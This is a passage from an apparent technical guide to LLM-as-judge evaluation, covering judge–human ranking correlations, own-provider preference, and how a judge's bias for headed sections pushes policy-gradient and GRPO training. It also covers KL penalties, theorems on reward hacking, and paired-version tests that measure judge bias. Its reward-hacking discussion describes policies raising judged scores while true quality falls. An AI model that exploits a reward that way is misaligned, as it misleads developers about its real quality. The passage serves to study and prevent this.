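| Judge | Provider | Kendall's tau | Preference for own provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.89 | −0.136 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.89 | +0.193 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.67 | +0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.67 | +0.129 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.17 | −0.039 |

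Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the strongest preference for its own provider and also one of the two best rankings. In the pairwise condition, its extra credit for Google's two models mostly widened leads they already had, because human voters put them first and fourth. Voters put Anthropic's three models in the last three places, and Haiku marked those models down, which also moved its scores towards the human order. Luna, by contrast, favoured the same three models by 0.245 and got 15 of 36 pairs wrong. Opus and Sonnet moved Claude Opus 4 up from seventh place to fourth.

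A tau of 0.89 is therefore not evidence that Flash-Lite is unbiased. If Google's models had been at the bottom of the human ranking, its preference for them would probably have moved them above better models.

It is less clear whether Luna is a bad judge in general. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off and cannot tell whether the model or this setting caused the poor result. Opus and Sonnet may also differ from the voters because the two models give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but the data are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

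Judges vary in whether they favour models from their own family. JuStRank found this preference in some judges but not consistently, and in Fiedler's biology test Gemma 4 marked down the model from its own family. A common precaution is to keep judges from grading their own family, as Vossler and colleagues do. In Han and Kim's data, this would have removed 31% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. It also would not have helped with Luna, which favoured another company's models.

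### Why a high correlation over a few models is weak evidence

Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a judge that scores at random gets the right ranking one time in six. With nine models, a perfect match by luck is practically impossible, but a ranking with a high tau can still contain serious errors. If a judge reverses the top three models and ranks the rest correctly, someone who uses the leaderboard to choose the best model would choose the third best. Yet only 3 of the 36 pairs are wrong, so tau is still 0.83, the same as for the best judge in JuStRank.

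Tau over nine models also doesn't show what kind of errors a judge makes. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with the voters as often as the real judges did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range these simulations produced, even when the judge clearly preferred one provider. Han and Kim saw these preferences only when they grouped the verdicts by provider.

How well a judge does in a test also depends heavily on which models the test includes. Thakur and colleagues' nine models ranged from the small Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and pairs that far apart are easy to order. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object in *The Progress Illusion* that researchers usually validate judges under conditions quite different from model development, where developers must compare systems of similar ability. A test can also miss a style bias if its models write in similar styles.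 The judge in the running example has a perfect tau of 1 on models A, B and C because all three use headed sections about equally often. A fair test of a judge needs some models that are close in quality but differ in style.

### When two judges agree

Without human labels, an obvious check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another provider, which removes errors that only one of the judges makes. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes showed a clear winner. Used alone, Luna reached a significant result on 14 pairs and was right on 7 of them. When they required Haiku to agree with Luna, 7 of the 8 remaining results were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs, and combining them didn't help because both were wrong about the same pair.

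A second judge also would not reveal a bias it shares with the first, and judges do share biases. In Fiedler's biology test, judges from two different developers agreed on the wrong winner by similar margins. Most judges in JuStRank overrated the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. In information retrieval, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a bias that applies to a whole type of system. LLM judges placed every search ranker built on a language model above a group of "oracle" rankers, while human assessments gave the reverse order.

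However, judges are not always at fault when they disagree with humans. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all contradicted the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons in which all three chose a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The excess could come from a shared bias or from mistaken votes, since each comparison had only one vote and three good judges will all contradict a voter who picked the worse answer.

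Telling these explanations apart requires more reliable labels. The labels have to cover answers from each model being compared, to show whether the judge's errors differ between models. A judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed, but only to a limited extent. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best unbiased combination of its verdicts with expert labels saves at most half the expert labels. A team that would need 1,000 expert grades to measure a leading model precisely enough without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

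## Working out what training does with the same bias

A leaderboard compares the average scores of different models, while training compares one model's answers to the same prompt. In the running example, where the judge adds 1.2 points for headed sections, the average bias differs by at most 0.048 points between models A, B and C. The bias differs by the full 1.2 points, 25 times as much, between an answer with headings and one without.

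### The policy gradient is a covariance

For each prompt, a policy gives every possible answer y a probability π(y). Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the network's parameters. For one small adjustment, g(y) is the relative rate at which π(y) changes. If g(y) is 0.5, a step of size 0.01 raises π(y) by 0.5%, for example from 20% to 20.1%.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever some answers gain, others lose. The average of g over the policy's answers is therefore zero:

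Σ π(y) g(y) = 0

The policy's average score on the prompt is Σ π(y) s(y), and the adjustment changes it at the rate Σ π(y) g(y) s(y). This is the average of g times s, and because g itself averages zero, it equals the covariance of the two:

rate of change of the average score = Cov(s, g)

The covariance is positive if the adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The policy gradient is the list of these covariances, one for each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the direction it gives.

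If the judge adds a constant c to every answer to a prompt, the rate changes by c × Σ π(y) g(y), which is zero because g averages zero on each prompt. The constant can therefore be any size and can differ from prompt to prompt.

The rest of the bias stays in. Noise is unrelated to g, so it makes single steps less accurate but cancels on average, which leaves

Cov(s, g) = Cov(q, g) + Cov(b, g)

In the running example, b is 1.2 for an answer with headed sections and 0 for any other. The covariance formula holds for any property of the answers, including whether they have headings, so the last term is 1.2 times the rate at which the feature share changes. With β for the slope, as before:

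rate of change of the judged average = rate of change of true quality + β × rate of change of the feature share

A judge's bias shifts a model's leaderboard score by the slope times the model's feature share, but it affects training through the slope times the *change* in that share. The 0.36 points that the earlier judge adds to every answer therefore have no effect on the gradient.

The current feature share still affects how fast the policy changes. If an adjustment only raises the odds of headed sections and leaves the content alone, the share changes at the rate p(1 − p), where p is the current share. That rate is 0.21 at a share of 30% but only about 0.01 at 1%. A policy that never writes headings gets no push towards them, however much the judge overrates them, because no sampled answer receives the bonus. A large slope is therefore most dangerous for a feature that the model already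 uses some of the time.

### One group of four answers

GRPO, the training method described earlier, estimates this covariance from each group of sampled answers. An answer's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and only the last has headed sections.

| Answer | True quality | Judged score | Deviation in true quality | Deviation in judged score | Advantage after division |
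|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.70 |
| 4 (headings) | 5.9 | 7.1 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +1.63 |

If the reward were true quality, training would reinforce answer 1 and make answer 4 less likely. With the judge's score as the reward, training reinforces answer 4 most, even though it is the worst of the four. Answer 1, the best, gets no reinforcement because the bonus for answer 4 raises the group's mean by 0.3 points, which cancels answer 1's lead over the mean. Best-of-n selection using the judge's score would also return answer 4.

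If the judge adds 2 points to all four answers, the scores become 8.4, 8.0, 8.1 and 9.1. The mean rises from 6.4 to 8.4, and every deviation stays the same.

The heading bonus also cancels in a group where all the answers have headings or none do. If 30% of answers have headings, this happens in 25% of groups of four and 6% of groups of eight, so the bias affects more prompts when groups are larger.

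Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small bias as harmful as a large one. Suppose the four answers are equally good and the judge has no noise. If the judge adds a bonus of 1.2 points for headings, the one answer with headings gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A bonus of 0.12 points gives exactly the same advantages, because the standard deviation is also ten times smaller. Noise in real scores keeps the standard deviation from getting this small. But on prompts where the answers hardly differ in quality, a slight bias in a very consistent judge can push a policy about as hard as a much larger bias in another judge.

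### How far the feature share rises

A single update changes little, so the result depends on what stops the process. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The usual choice is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, the divergence is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

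KL(π, π₀) is zero when the new policy π and the starting model π₀ are identical, and it grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ rarely gave. Training maximizes the average score minus λ × KL(π, π₀), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Papers usually write β for this number, but β already stands for the slope here.

The best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(s(y)/λ) / Z

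Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for s(y) and substituting it into the objective gives λ log Z − λ × KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Adding a constant to all the scores multiplies Z and every e^(s(y)/λ) by the same factor, so it again has no effect.

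Now suppose that headed sections are slightly harmful, costing readers 0.2 points of true quality, perhaps because they break up short answers. The judge still overrates them by 1.2 points, so adding headings raises an answer's score by 1.0. Compared with the same content in plain form, an answer with headings gains a factor of e^(1.0/λ) in probability. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of headings by

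exp((1.2 − 0.2)/λ)

A feature share of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training at λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, which raises them to 3.17 and the share to 76%. At λ = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000. The table also shows the share that training on true quality would produce.

| Penalty strength λ | Feature share with the judge's score as reward | Feature share with true quality as reward |
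|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 28% |
| 1 | 54% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 22% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | 5% |

Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts headings in every answer if adding them raises the judge's score at all, even by 0.01 points. The size of the increase affects only how quickly training reaches that policy.

A KL penalty offers little protection against a feature that the starting model already uses often. Raising the share of answers with headings from 30% to 100% adds only log(1/0.3), or 1.2, to the divergence, however long the answers are. At λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.12 points, while the extra headings add 0.7. The penalty protects better against rare features. If the starting model used headings in one answer in a thousand, the share after training would still be below 1% at λ = 0.5, but it would reach 96% at λ = 0.1.

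These values of λ assume scores from 0 to 10. If the developers divide the scores by ten, they must also divide λ by ten to get the same result. A penalty strength copied from a project with a different score scale may therefore be far too weak or too strong.

The calculation assumes that headings add the same 1.0 points to every answer, that no score hits the top of the scale, and that the starting model's answers with headings are as good in content as those without. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which requires a network that can set the probability of each answer freely. Real runs often stop earlier, and a network that learns to use headings on one prompt will use them on others too. The percentages are therefore rough, but the direction of the change depends only on whether the judge's score goes up when an answer gains headings.

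### Whether a judge can avoid every reversal

Ideally, a policy could never raise its judged score while its true quality fell. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a pair of reward functions, such as true quality and a judge's score, *hackable* on a set of policies if the functions rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under either function doesn't count. The functions are *equivalent* if they order all the policies the same way, and a function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value.

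One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, then among the eight sets of rooms it could clean, a set that earns the robot more is never worth less to the owner. If it gets a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner.

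The safe version also fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. If only the attic and bedroom are rewarded, the first robot earns 0 and the second averages 0.5, but the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second averages only 0.5. The reward function is the same as before, but random choice adds policies that can be ranked in the wrong order.

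Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set of policies, every true reward function has a non-trivial substitute that isn't equivalent to it but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. They also prove that if the set contains an open region, any two non-trivial reward functions that aren't equivalent rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. An open region contains a policy and all the policies close to it, so probability can move a little in any direction.

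*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about learned models of an environment, corrects what it describes as a minor oversight in the finite theorem. The theorem fails when all the policies lie on one line, as do three policies that differ only in how often they use headings. Their average scores rise or fall linearly with that frequency, so the sign of the slope determines their whole order. A substitute reward therefore matches the true order, reverses it completely, or has a slope of zero and is trivial. The original proof changes the true reward gradually and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. On a line, all the policies tie at that point. The corrected theorem excludes this case.

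The four answers show why reversals are unavoidable in an open region. For any policy that gives answer 1 some probability, moving one percentage point of it to answer 4 raises the average judged score by 0.007 and lowers true quality by 0.005. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves more generally that there is a reversal if any small change raises one average and lowers the other, and that the two functions order all the policies alike if no such change exists anywhere in the region. Considering only good policies does not prevent reversals, because the policies that score close to the best also contain an open region.

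A leaderboard is a finite set of policies. On models A, B and C, the judge in the running example is equivalent to true quality in this sense, because both order the models the same way. Adding model D, which uses headings in 90% of its answers, makes the judge and true quality a hackable pair. The finite theorem explains how a judge can rank every model on a leaderboard correctly and still misrank policies in between, but it doesn't make any particular judge safe for ranking.

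The theorems do not show that training will reach a reversal, and the definition counts a reversal of any size. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reversal may involve a policy that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot also solve climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

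The second theorem may not apply to a real language model. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can reach may not include an open region. For infinite sets without an open region, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a substitute avoids every reversal and one where it does not. The heading example does not depend on the theorem. If a network can change how many of its answers have headings without changing their content, each extra headed answer raises the judged average and lowers true quality, so the judged average puts all such policies in the wrong order.

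### Paying for a measure

Economists had already met this problem in the design of pay. An employer often can't measure what a worker contributes and has to pay for something measurable instead. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the example of Sears, which paid mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorized. The mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

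In his model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. Each task has one effect on the worker's real contribution and another on the performance measure. The worker gets a salary plus a bonus for each point of measured performance, and puts effort into each task in proportion to the bonus rate and to the task's effect on the measure. The salary doesn't affect this choice, just as adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the policy gradient.

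Suppose an employer pays a writer by the judge's score. A unit of effort on content raises both true quality and the score by 1 point. A unit of effort on headings also raises the score by 1 point but lowers true quality by 0.2. As in Gibbons's model, the cost of effort on each task is half its square. The writer puts equal effort into headings and content at any bonus rate. The best the employer can do is lower the bonus to 0.4 per point, from the 1 per point that would be right if the score measured true quality. Increasing the KL penalty has a similar effect on a policy, since it weakens the incentive without changing what the judge rewards.

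*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterizes performance measures by their distortion and risk. According to *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006), Baker measures distortion as the angle between two lists of marginal effects. The first list gives how much each task adds to the real contribution, and the second gives how much each task adds to the performance measure. For the writer, the lists are (1, −0.2) and (1, 1.0), so the angle is about 56 degrees. A perfectly aligned measure would have an angle of zero.

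This angle doesn't depend on the correlation between the measure and the real contribution. Gibbons credits Baker with correcting the common belief that a high correlation makes a good performance measure. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect the long term. Similarly, differences between prompts can affect both a judge's scores and the real quality of responses, making the two correlate, as they did in Landesberg's data.

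A measure can also be informative until someone attaches a reward to it. Kaarbøe and Olsen borrow Baker's example of a school system that tests students but doesn't use the results to motivate teachers. If it did, teachers would teach to the test, and scores would rise without an equal gain in learning. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, test for such distortion by estimating how much the association between a measure and the organization's true goal changes when the organization introduces the measure.

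Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good results could help their careers. Leaderboards may create a similar incentive for developers. A team that never trains on a judge's scores but keeps whichever version of its model ranks highest still selects for whatever the judge overrates, though much less strongly than training would.

### When quality differences outweigh the bias

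It may seem that a small bias won't matter if the answers differ a lot in real quality. Whether this is true depends on how the quality differences relate to the feature. For an adjustment that only changes how often the policy uses headings, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average score of answers with headings − average score of answers without)

The bias adds 1.2 points to the difference in brackets, so the policy moves away from headings only if its plain answers average more than 1.2 points better in true quality than its answers with headings to the same prompts. In the group of four, the plain answers average 6.17, so training makes answer 4 less likely only if its true quality is below 4.97. By comparison, a true lead of 0.05 points is enough to keep any two of models A, B and C in the right order.

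Quality differences unrelated to headings don't reduce the push towards them. If half the answers to a prompt are excellent and half are poor, with headings equally common in both halves, training makes both excellent answers and headings more likely. At the KL-penalized optimum with λ = 0.5, 76% of answers still have headings, however widely the content varies in quality.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this somewhat. The 1.2-point bonus is 2.8 standard deviations in the group of four, but only 0.6 in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Large quality differences can therefore slow the rise in headings, and with a KL penalty they also limit how far it goes, but they don't change its direction.

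Large quality differences can make training worthwhile despite the bias. Suppose the content quality of the starting model's answers to each prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Training to the KL-penalized optimum then raises average content quality by σ²/λ. With σ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, content improves by 0.18 points, while the extra headings lower quality by 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.09, so true quality rises by about 0.09 points. With σ = 0.2, content improves by only 0.08, and the trained model is slightly worse than the starting model.

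Even in the better case, the judge greatly exaggerates the improvement. The average judged score rises by 0.64 points, 0.18 from content and 0.46 from headings, but only about a seventh of the total rise is real. Training on true quality would have improved the model by almost 0.2 points, about twice the real gain.

The damage in this example is limited because a policy can't use headings in more than 100% of its answers. Going from 30% to 100% lowers true quality by at most 0.14 points. A feature without such a ceiling can do more harm. If a judge gives extra credit for every added paragraph, a policy can keep adding paragraphs long after they stop being useful.

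The balance can also change during a run. Once a policy has learned to give good answers, its answers to the same prompt may differ less in quality, so the bonus accounts for a larger share of the differences in score. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in other areas of reinforcement learning in which the true reward rose along with the flawed one for a while, then collapsed as the flawed reward kept rising. An early improvement in true quality therefore does not show that the judge is safe to train on for longer.

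## Measuring the bias on answers to the same prompt

The running example assumes a judge that adds 1.2 points for sections with headings. To measure this number for a real judge, you need two versions of each answer that differ only in the headings.

### The paired-version test

The test has five steps.

1. Choose a feature and define it precisely enough to count, for example "at least two headings".
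2. Collect answers from every model on the leaderboard to the same prompts. Make two versions of each answer, one with the feature and one without, and keep the content the same.
3. Have the judge score each version separately, with its usual instructions.
4. Subtract the plain version's score from the other version's score, and average the differences for each model.
5. Count how many of each model's original answers have the feature.

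The subtraction removes the answer's true quality and anything the judge adds to every answer to that prompt, leaving the effect of the feature plus noise. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias similarly. An unbiased judge gives an answer the same expected score before and after a change that preserves the answer's facts and logic.

Suppose the averages are 1.22 for model A, 1.17 for B and 1.21 for C. Their mean, 1.2, is the slope. The averages are close together, so the judge gives about the same credit for headings whichever model wrote the answer. Multiplying the slope by each model's feature share gives that model's average bias. The shared part of these biases is 0.36, and the largest difference between them is 0.048. If B's average had been 2.0, its bias would be 2.0 × 32%, or 0.64, which would give it an undeserved advantage of about 0.3 points over C, although both use headings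 about equally often.

It helps to record the effect of removing headings separately from the effect of adding them. Removing headings measures the bonus in leaderboard scores, where only answers that already have headings receive it. Adding them measures what a policy gains in training when it puts headings on answers that would otherwise be plain, and this gain may be larger for long answers than for short ones.

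If the feature has some value to readers, part of the slope isn't bias, so people should compare some of the pairs too. The test also needs control pairs that differ in quality, because a judge that gives every answer an 8 would have a slope of zero. Soumik included 25 pairs in which one answer was a cut-off copy of the other. All five judges, including the three that favoured needlessly expanded answers, chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs.

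A judge that picks the better of two answers can compare the two versions directly, in both orders. Soumik's markdown version originally always came first, so he added pairs in the reverse order to separate the effect of formatting from that of position. A direct comparison may show only the direction of the bias. If the version with headings wins every time, the bonus for headings could be moderate or enormous. Comparing each version with other answers, some better and some worse, shows how large a difference in quality the headings can outweigh.

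### Why leaderboard data cannot replace the test

Checking whether models with more headings get higher scores can mismeasure the bias, because the models also differ in quality. In the running example, a straight line fitted to the three models' judged averages and feature shares has a slope of −16.3 points, while the true slope is +1.2. The best model happens to use the fewest headings, so its lead shows up in the fitted slope as a penalty for headings.

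Measuring own-family preference from observed scores runs into the same difficulty. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had judges score selections made by several models, including the judges themselves. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave their own selections high scores, but other judges did too, so part of the apparent preference probably reflects the quality of the selections.

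For judges that compare answers, the proof by Xu and colleagues that ordinary comparisons determine only quality plus bias takes a few lines. Their Bradley–Terry model gives answer a, shown first, a lead of z over answer b, with

z = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the bonus for elaboration, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract it from c:

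(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

Every δ cancels, so the predicted verdicts stay the same. If a plain answer has quality 2.0, an elaborate one has quality 1.0, and c is 1.5, the elaborate answer leads by 0.5. It also leads by 0.5 if its quality is 2.5 and c is zero. The position term κ can be separated from quality, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

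Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 pools of verdicts from four judges. Each pool contained 8 to 40 contents, each in a plain and an elaborate version. For different values of c, a program found the qualities that best fit the verdicts and calculated the probability of the verdicts given those qualities. When the program gave each version its own quality, every value of c fitted equally well, with a difference of 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, as the algebra requires.

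A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, and a difference of one nat between two values of c means that one makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as the other. When the program gave both versions of a content the same quality, the log-likelihood of the same verdicts did depend on c. It varied by 10.8 nats with 8 contents and 172.7 nats with 40, over a range from 1 below the best estimate to 1 above it. A difference of 10.8 nats means that the best value in that range makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst.

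This works because the quality terms cancel when the judge compares two versions of the same content. But if one version is better, the program counts the difference in quality as bias.

### What a correction without paired versions assumes

A program will usually print an estimate of c even without paired versions, because the fit normally includes a prior that favors small values and so picks one solution among those that fit equally well. Xu and colleagues show that with a weak prior, the estimate is roughly the difference in apparent quality between answers with and without the feature. The estimate therefore treats the whole difference as bias. If answers with headings are truly 0.8 points better on average and the judge adds another 1.2, the correction subtracts about 2.0, which removes the real 0.8-point advantage along with the bias.

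Such a correction therefore helps only if quality and the feature are weakly correlated. In simulations, its benefit shrank as the correlation rose, and it became harmful at a correlation of 0.22 for a weak bias and 0.60 for a strong one. This crossing point was also lower in small pools, so neither value can serve as a general threshold.

The same reversal appears in real data. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tend to be better, and the method found 43% of the best summaries after correcting for length, down from 52%. On one part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look attractive, a correction raised agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. That correction used human verdicts to separate quality from length, so it shows that length was misleading there, but not that this could have been detected from the judge's comparisons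 alone.

### Differences among fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues also tested fifteen judges on pools of 30 short texts about the Moon. Each text had six statements, and in five of the texts all six were true. They added empty elaboration independently of accuracy, so the assumption behind the correction holds in this test. For seven of the judges, the table shows the share of the five fully correct texts that each placed in its top five.

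| Judge | Pools | Estimated bonus for elaboration | Found without correction | Found with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

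The stronger judges found the best texts without correction, but they could still be biased. DeepSeek-V4-flash found all five despite an estimated bonus almost two thirds as large as GPT-4o-mini's. When two answers in a training group are equally accurate, that bonus could still decide which one scores higher.

The estimates are useful for comparing judges but not as absolute sizes. GPT-4o-mini's estimate implies that it picks the more elaborate of two otherwise equal answers about 70% of the time, but in the direct test it did so every time. The prior pulls the estimates towards zero, which probably explains at least part of the gap. The results for Opus are also limited to one pool and one kind of elaboration.

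### Rewriting that changes more than the feature

A rewrite that adds a fact or drops a caveat changes the answer's true quality, which the test then counts as bias. Ballı (2026) describes a related failure in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*. Ballı had language models write false answers in Turkish and English to test whether judges could tell them from true ones. A length limit meant for the judges also applied to the models writing the answers, and it cut one model's answers to a few words. This produced a 32-point difference between the languages in one judge's accuracy. The effect was statistically robust, so a significance test would not have exposed the mistake, but reading a sample of the answers would have.

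Zhou and colleagues had a strong model check their altered pairs and removed those in which the worse answer had become the better one. This check catches reversals but not small changes in quality, which matter when the slope is only a few tenths of a point. Edits made by fixed rules are safer. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changes only spelling and punctuation, using rules that never add, remove or reorder content words, though the paper does not verify every altered text. A script can also remove markdown symbols by fixed rules.

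A person or a language model usually has to add the headings. If a model writes the headed versions and the plain versions are the originals, the two also differ in wording. A judge might score the rewriter's wording 0.3 points higher, in which case the test would return 1.5 instead of 1.2. Having the same model rewrite both versions removes most of this error. Repeating the test with a rewriter from another developer shows how much of the slope depends on the rewriter.

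### Too few prompts

If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 prompts give a standard error of 0.2, a sixth of the slope in the running example. Scoring the same 25 pairs many times reduces the judge's noise but not the variation between prompts. The number of independent units also limits significance tests. Xu and colleagues point out that their exact test on five pools cannot give a p-value below 0.063, even if the correction helps in all five.

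All models should answer the same prompts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined decisions by language models, including hiring decisions. The effect of an applicant's race seemed to depend on how the instructions were worded, but this dependence disappeared when the analysis used the same applications for each wording.

With enough prompts, even a trivial bias becomes statistically significant. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), 81 of 88 combinations of a judge and a bias test showed a significant effect, but only 43 exceeded the paper's margin of 5 changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance. When a judge is consistent, a handful of changed verdicts is enough to produce a significant result. It is therefore better to report the slope with its confidence interval, alongside how much scores change when the judge scores an unaltered answer twice. *Rubric Semantics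 or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether judges follow a rubric when its numbers are reversed.

### Bounded scales that imitate a bias

The ceiling that can distort a ranking can also distort this test, by making a judge seem to treat models differently when it doesn't. Suppose all of model A's plain answers score 6.0, while half of C's score 5.0 and half score 9.4. Headings add 1.2 points to A's answers and to C's weaker ones, but only 0.6 to C's stronger ones, because the scale ends at 10. The test therefore returns 1.2 for A and 0.9 for C. The cap does lower C's leaderboard score, but the judge has the same bias toward headings for both models.

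*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) makes a comparison that is open to this error. For papers with both human reviews and reviews written with the help of a language model, it subtracts the human rating from the model-assisted one. The difference averages 0.340 for papers written with a model's help and 0.244 for other papers, which is weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058). If the model-assisted papers also had lower human ratings, their ratings had more room to rise, and some of the gap could appear without any favouritism.

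A judge that rarely gives the lowest score can cause the same problem. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how much models reinforce users' parasocial behaviour, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, by comparing scores in a test condition and a control condition. One of its two judges rarely gave a 0, which raised the control scores and shrank or reversed some of the differences. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.98, so comparing only the rankings would not have revealed that the judges disagreed about the direction of the effect in 7 of 24 comparisons.

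Statisticians call comparing slopes between models a difference in differences. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, describe using it on limited outcomes as problematic and recommend statistical models suited to the type of outcome. For yes/no grades, for example, the same bonus on the log-odds scale can raise acceptance from 50% to 73% for one model and from 90% to 96% for another.

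A histogram of the judge's scores shows whether the problem is likely. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the scores of two Qwen judges clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale. If scores cluster this way, one can repeat the calculation without the answers near the end of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this on a scale ending at 5 and still found an average shift of −0.227, so the ceiling alone could not explain the effect. Another remedy is a Tobit model, which treats a score at the top as "at least this high". In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of human attitudes, a Tobit model gave larger effects than ordinary regression in an experiment where many more participants chose the maximum after the treatment.

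### Features nobody tested

A small slope for every tested feature doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased, because the test covers only features that someone thought of. Zhou and colleagues' list of twelve biases is a good start, and includes citations, flattery, emotional tone and precise-looking details as well as length, formatting and confident tone, but even a long list can miss something. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length, markdown and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the match.

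### Deciding what the judge can be used for

A bias that looks small on the judge's scale may still matter. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), changing only a document's filename typically shifted its score by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. The largest shift for one document, with Claude Sonnet as the judge, was 0.85 points. That is about 44% of the gap between Sonnet's highest and lowest average document scores.

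For a ranking, you can compare the differential part with the smallest gap between models that you need to resolve. For training, you can compare the slope with the usual spread of true quality among one model's answers to the same prompt. You can estimate this spread by having experts grade several answers to each of a few dozen prompts and calculating the standard deviation within each prompt, allowing for disagreement between the experts.

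Both numbers in each comparison must be in the same units. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges use a five-point scale to rate answers known to be right or wrong. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were 1.59 points apart without the correct answer in the prompt and 3.30 points apart with it. A slope of 0.4 would be a quarter of that gap in the first case but an eighth in the second.

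| | Slope well below the spread of quality within a prompt | Slope close to or above that spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Differential part below the smallest gap** | The ranking holds. Training is possible, but the feature will still become more common. | The ranking holds. Do not train on the uncorrected scores. |
| **Differential part equal to or above the smallest gap** | The order of close models is uncertain. Training is possible, with the same caution. | Use the uncorrected scores for neither purpose. |

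The cautious choice is to use the upper end of the confidence interval for each bias. Models A, B and C belong in the upper right cell. Their largest difference in bias is 0.048 points and the smallest judged gap is 0.524, but the slope of 1.2 is about six times the spread of 0.2 in the earlier group of four answers. Adding model D moves the example to the lower right, because the heading bonus alone puts D ahead of C. The lower left cell applies when the slope is small but the models are nearly equal and have very different feature shares. For example, with a slope of 0.05 and feature shares of 10% and 90%, the difference in bias is 0.04 points, enough to reverse a true gap of 0.03.

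## Three biases recorded in both uses: formatting, answer length and translation metrics

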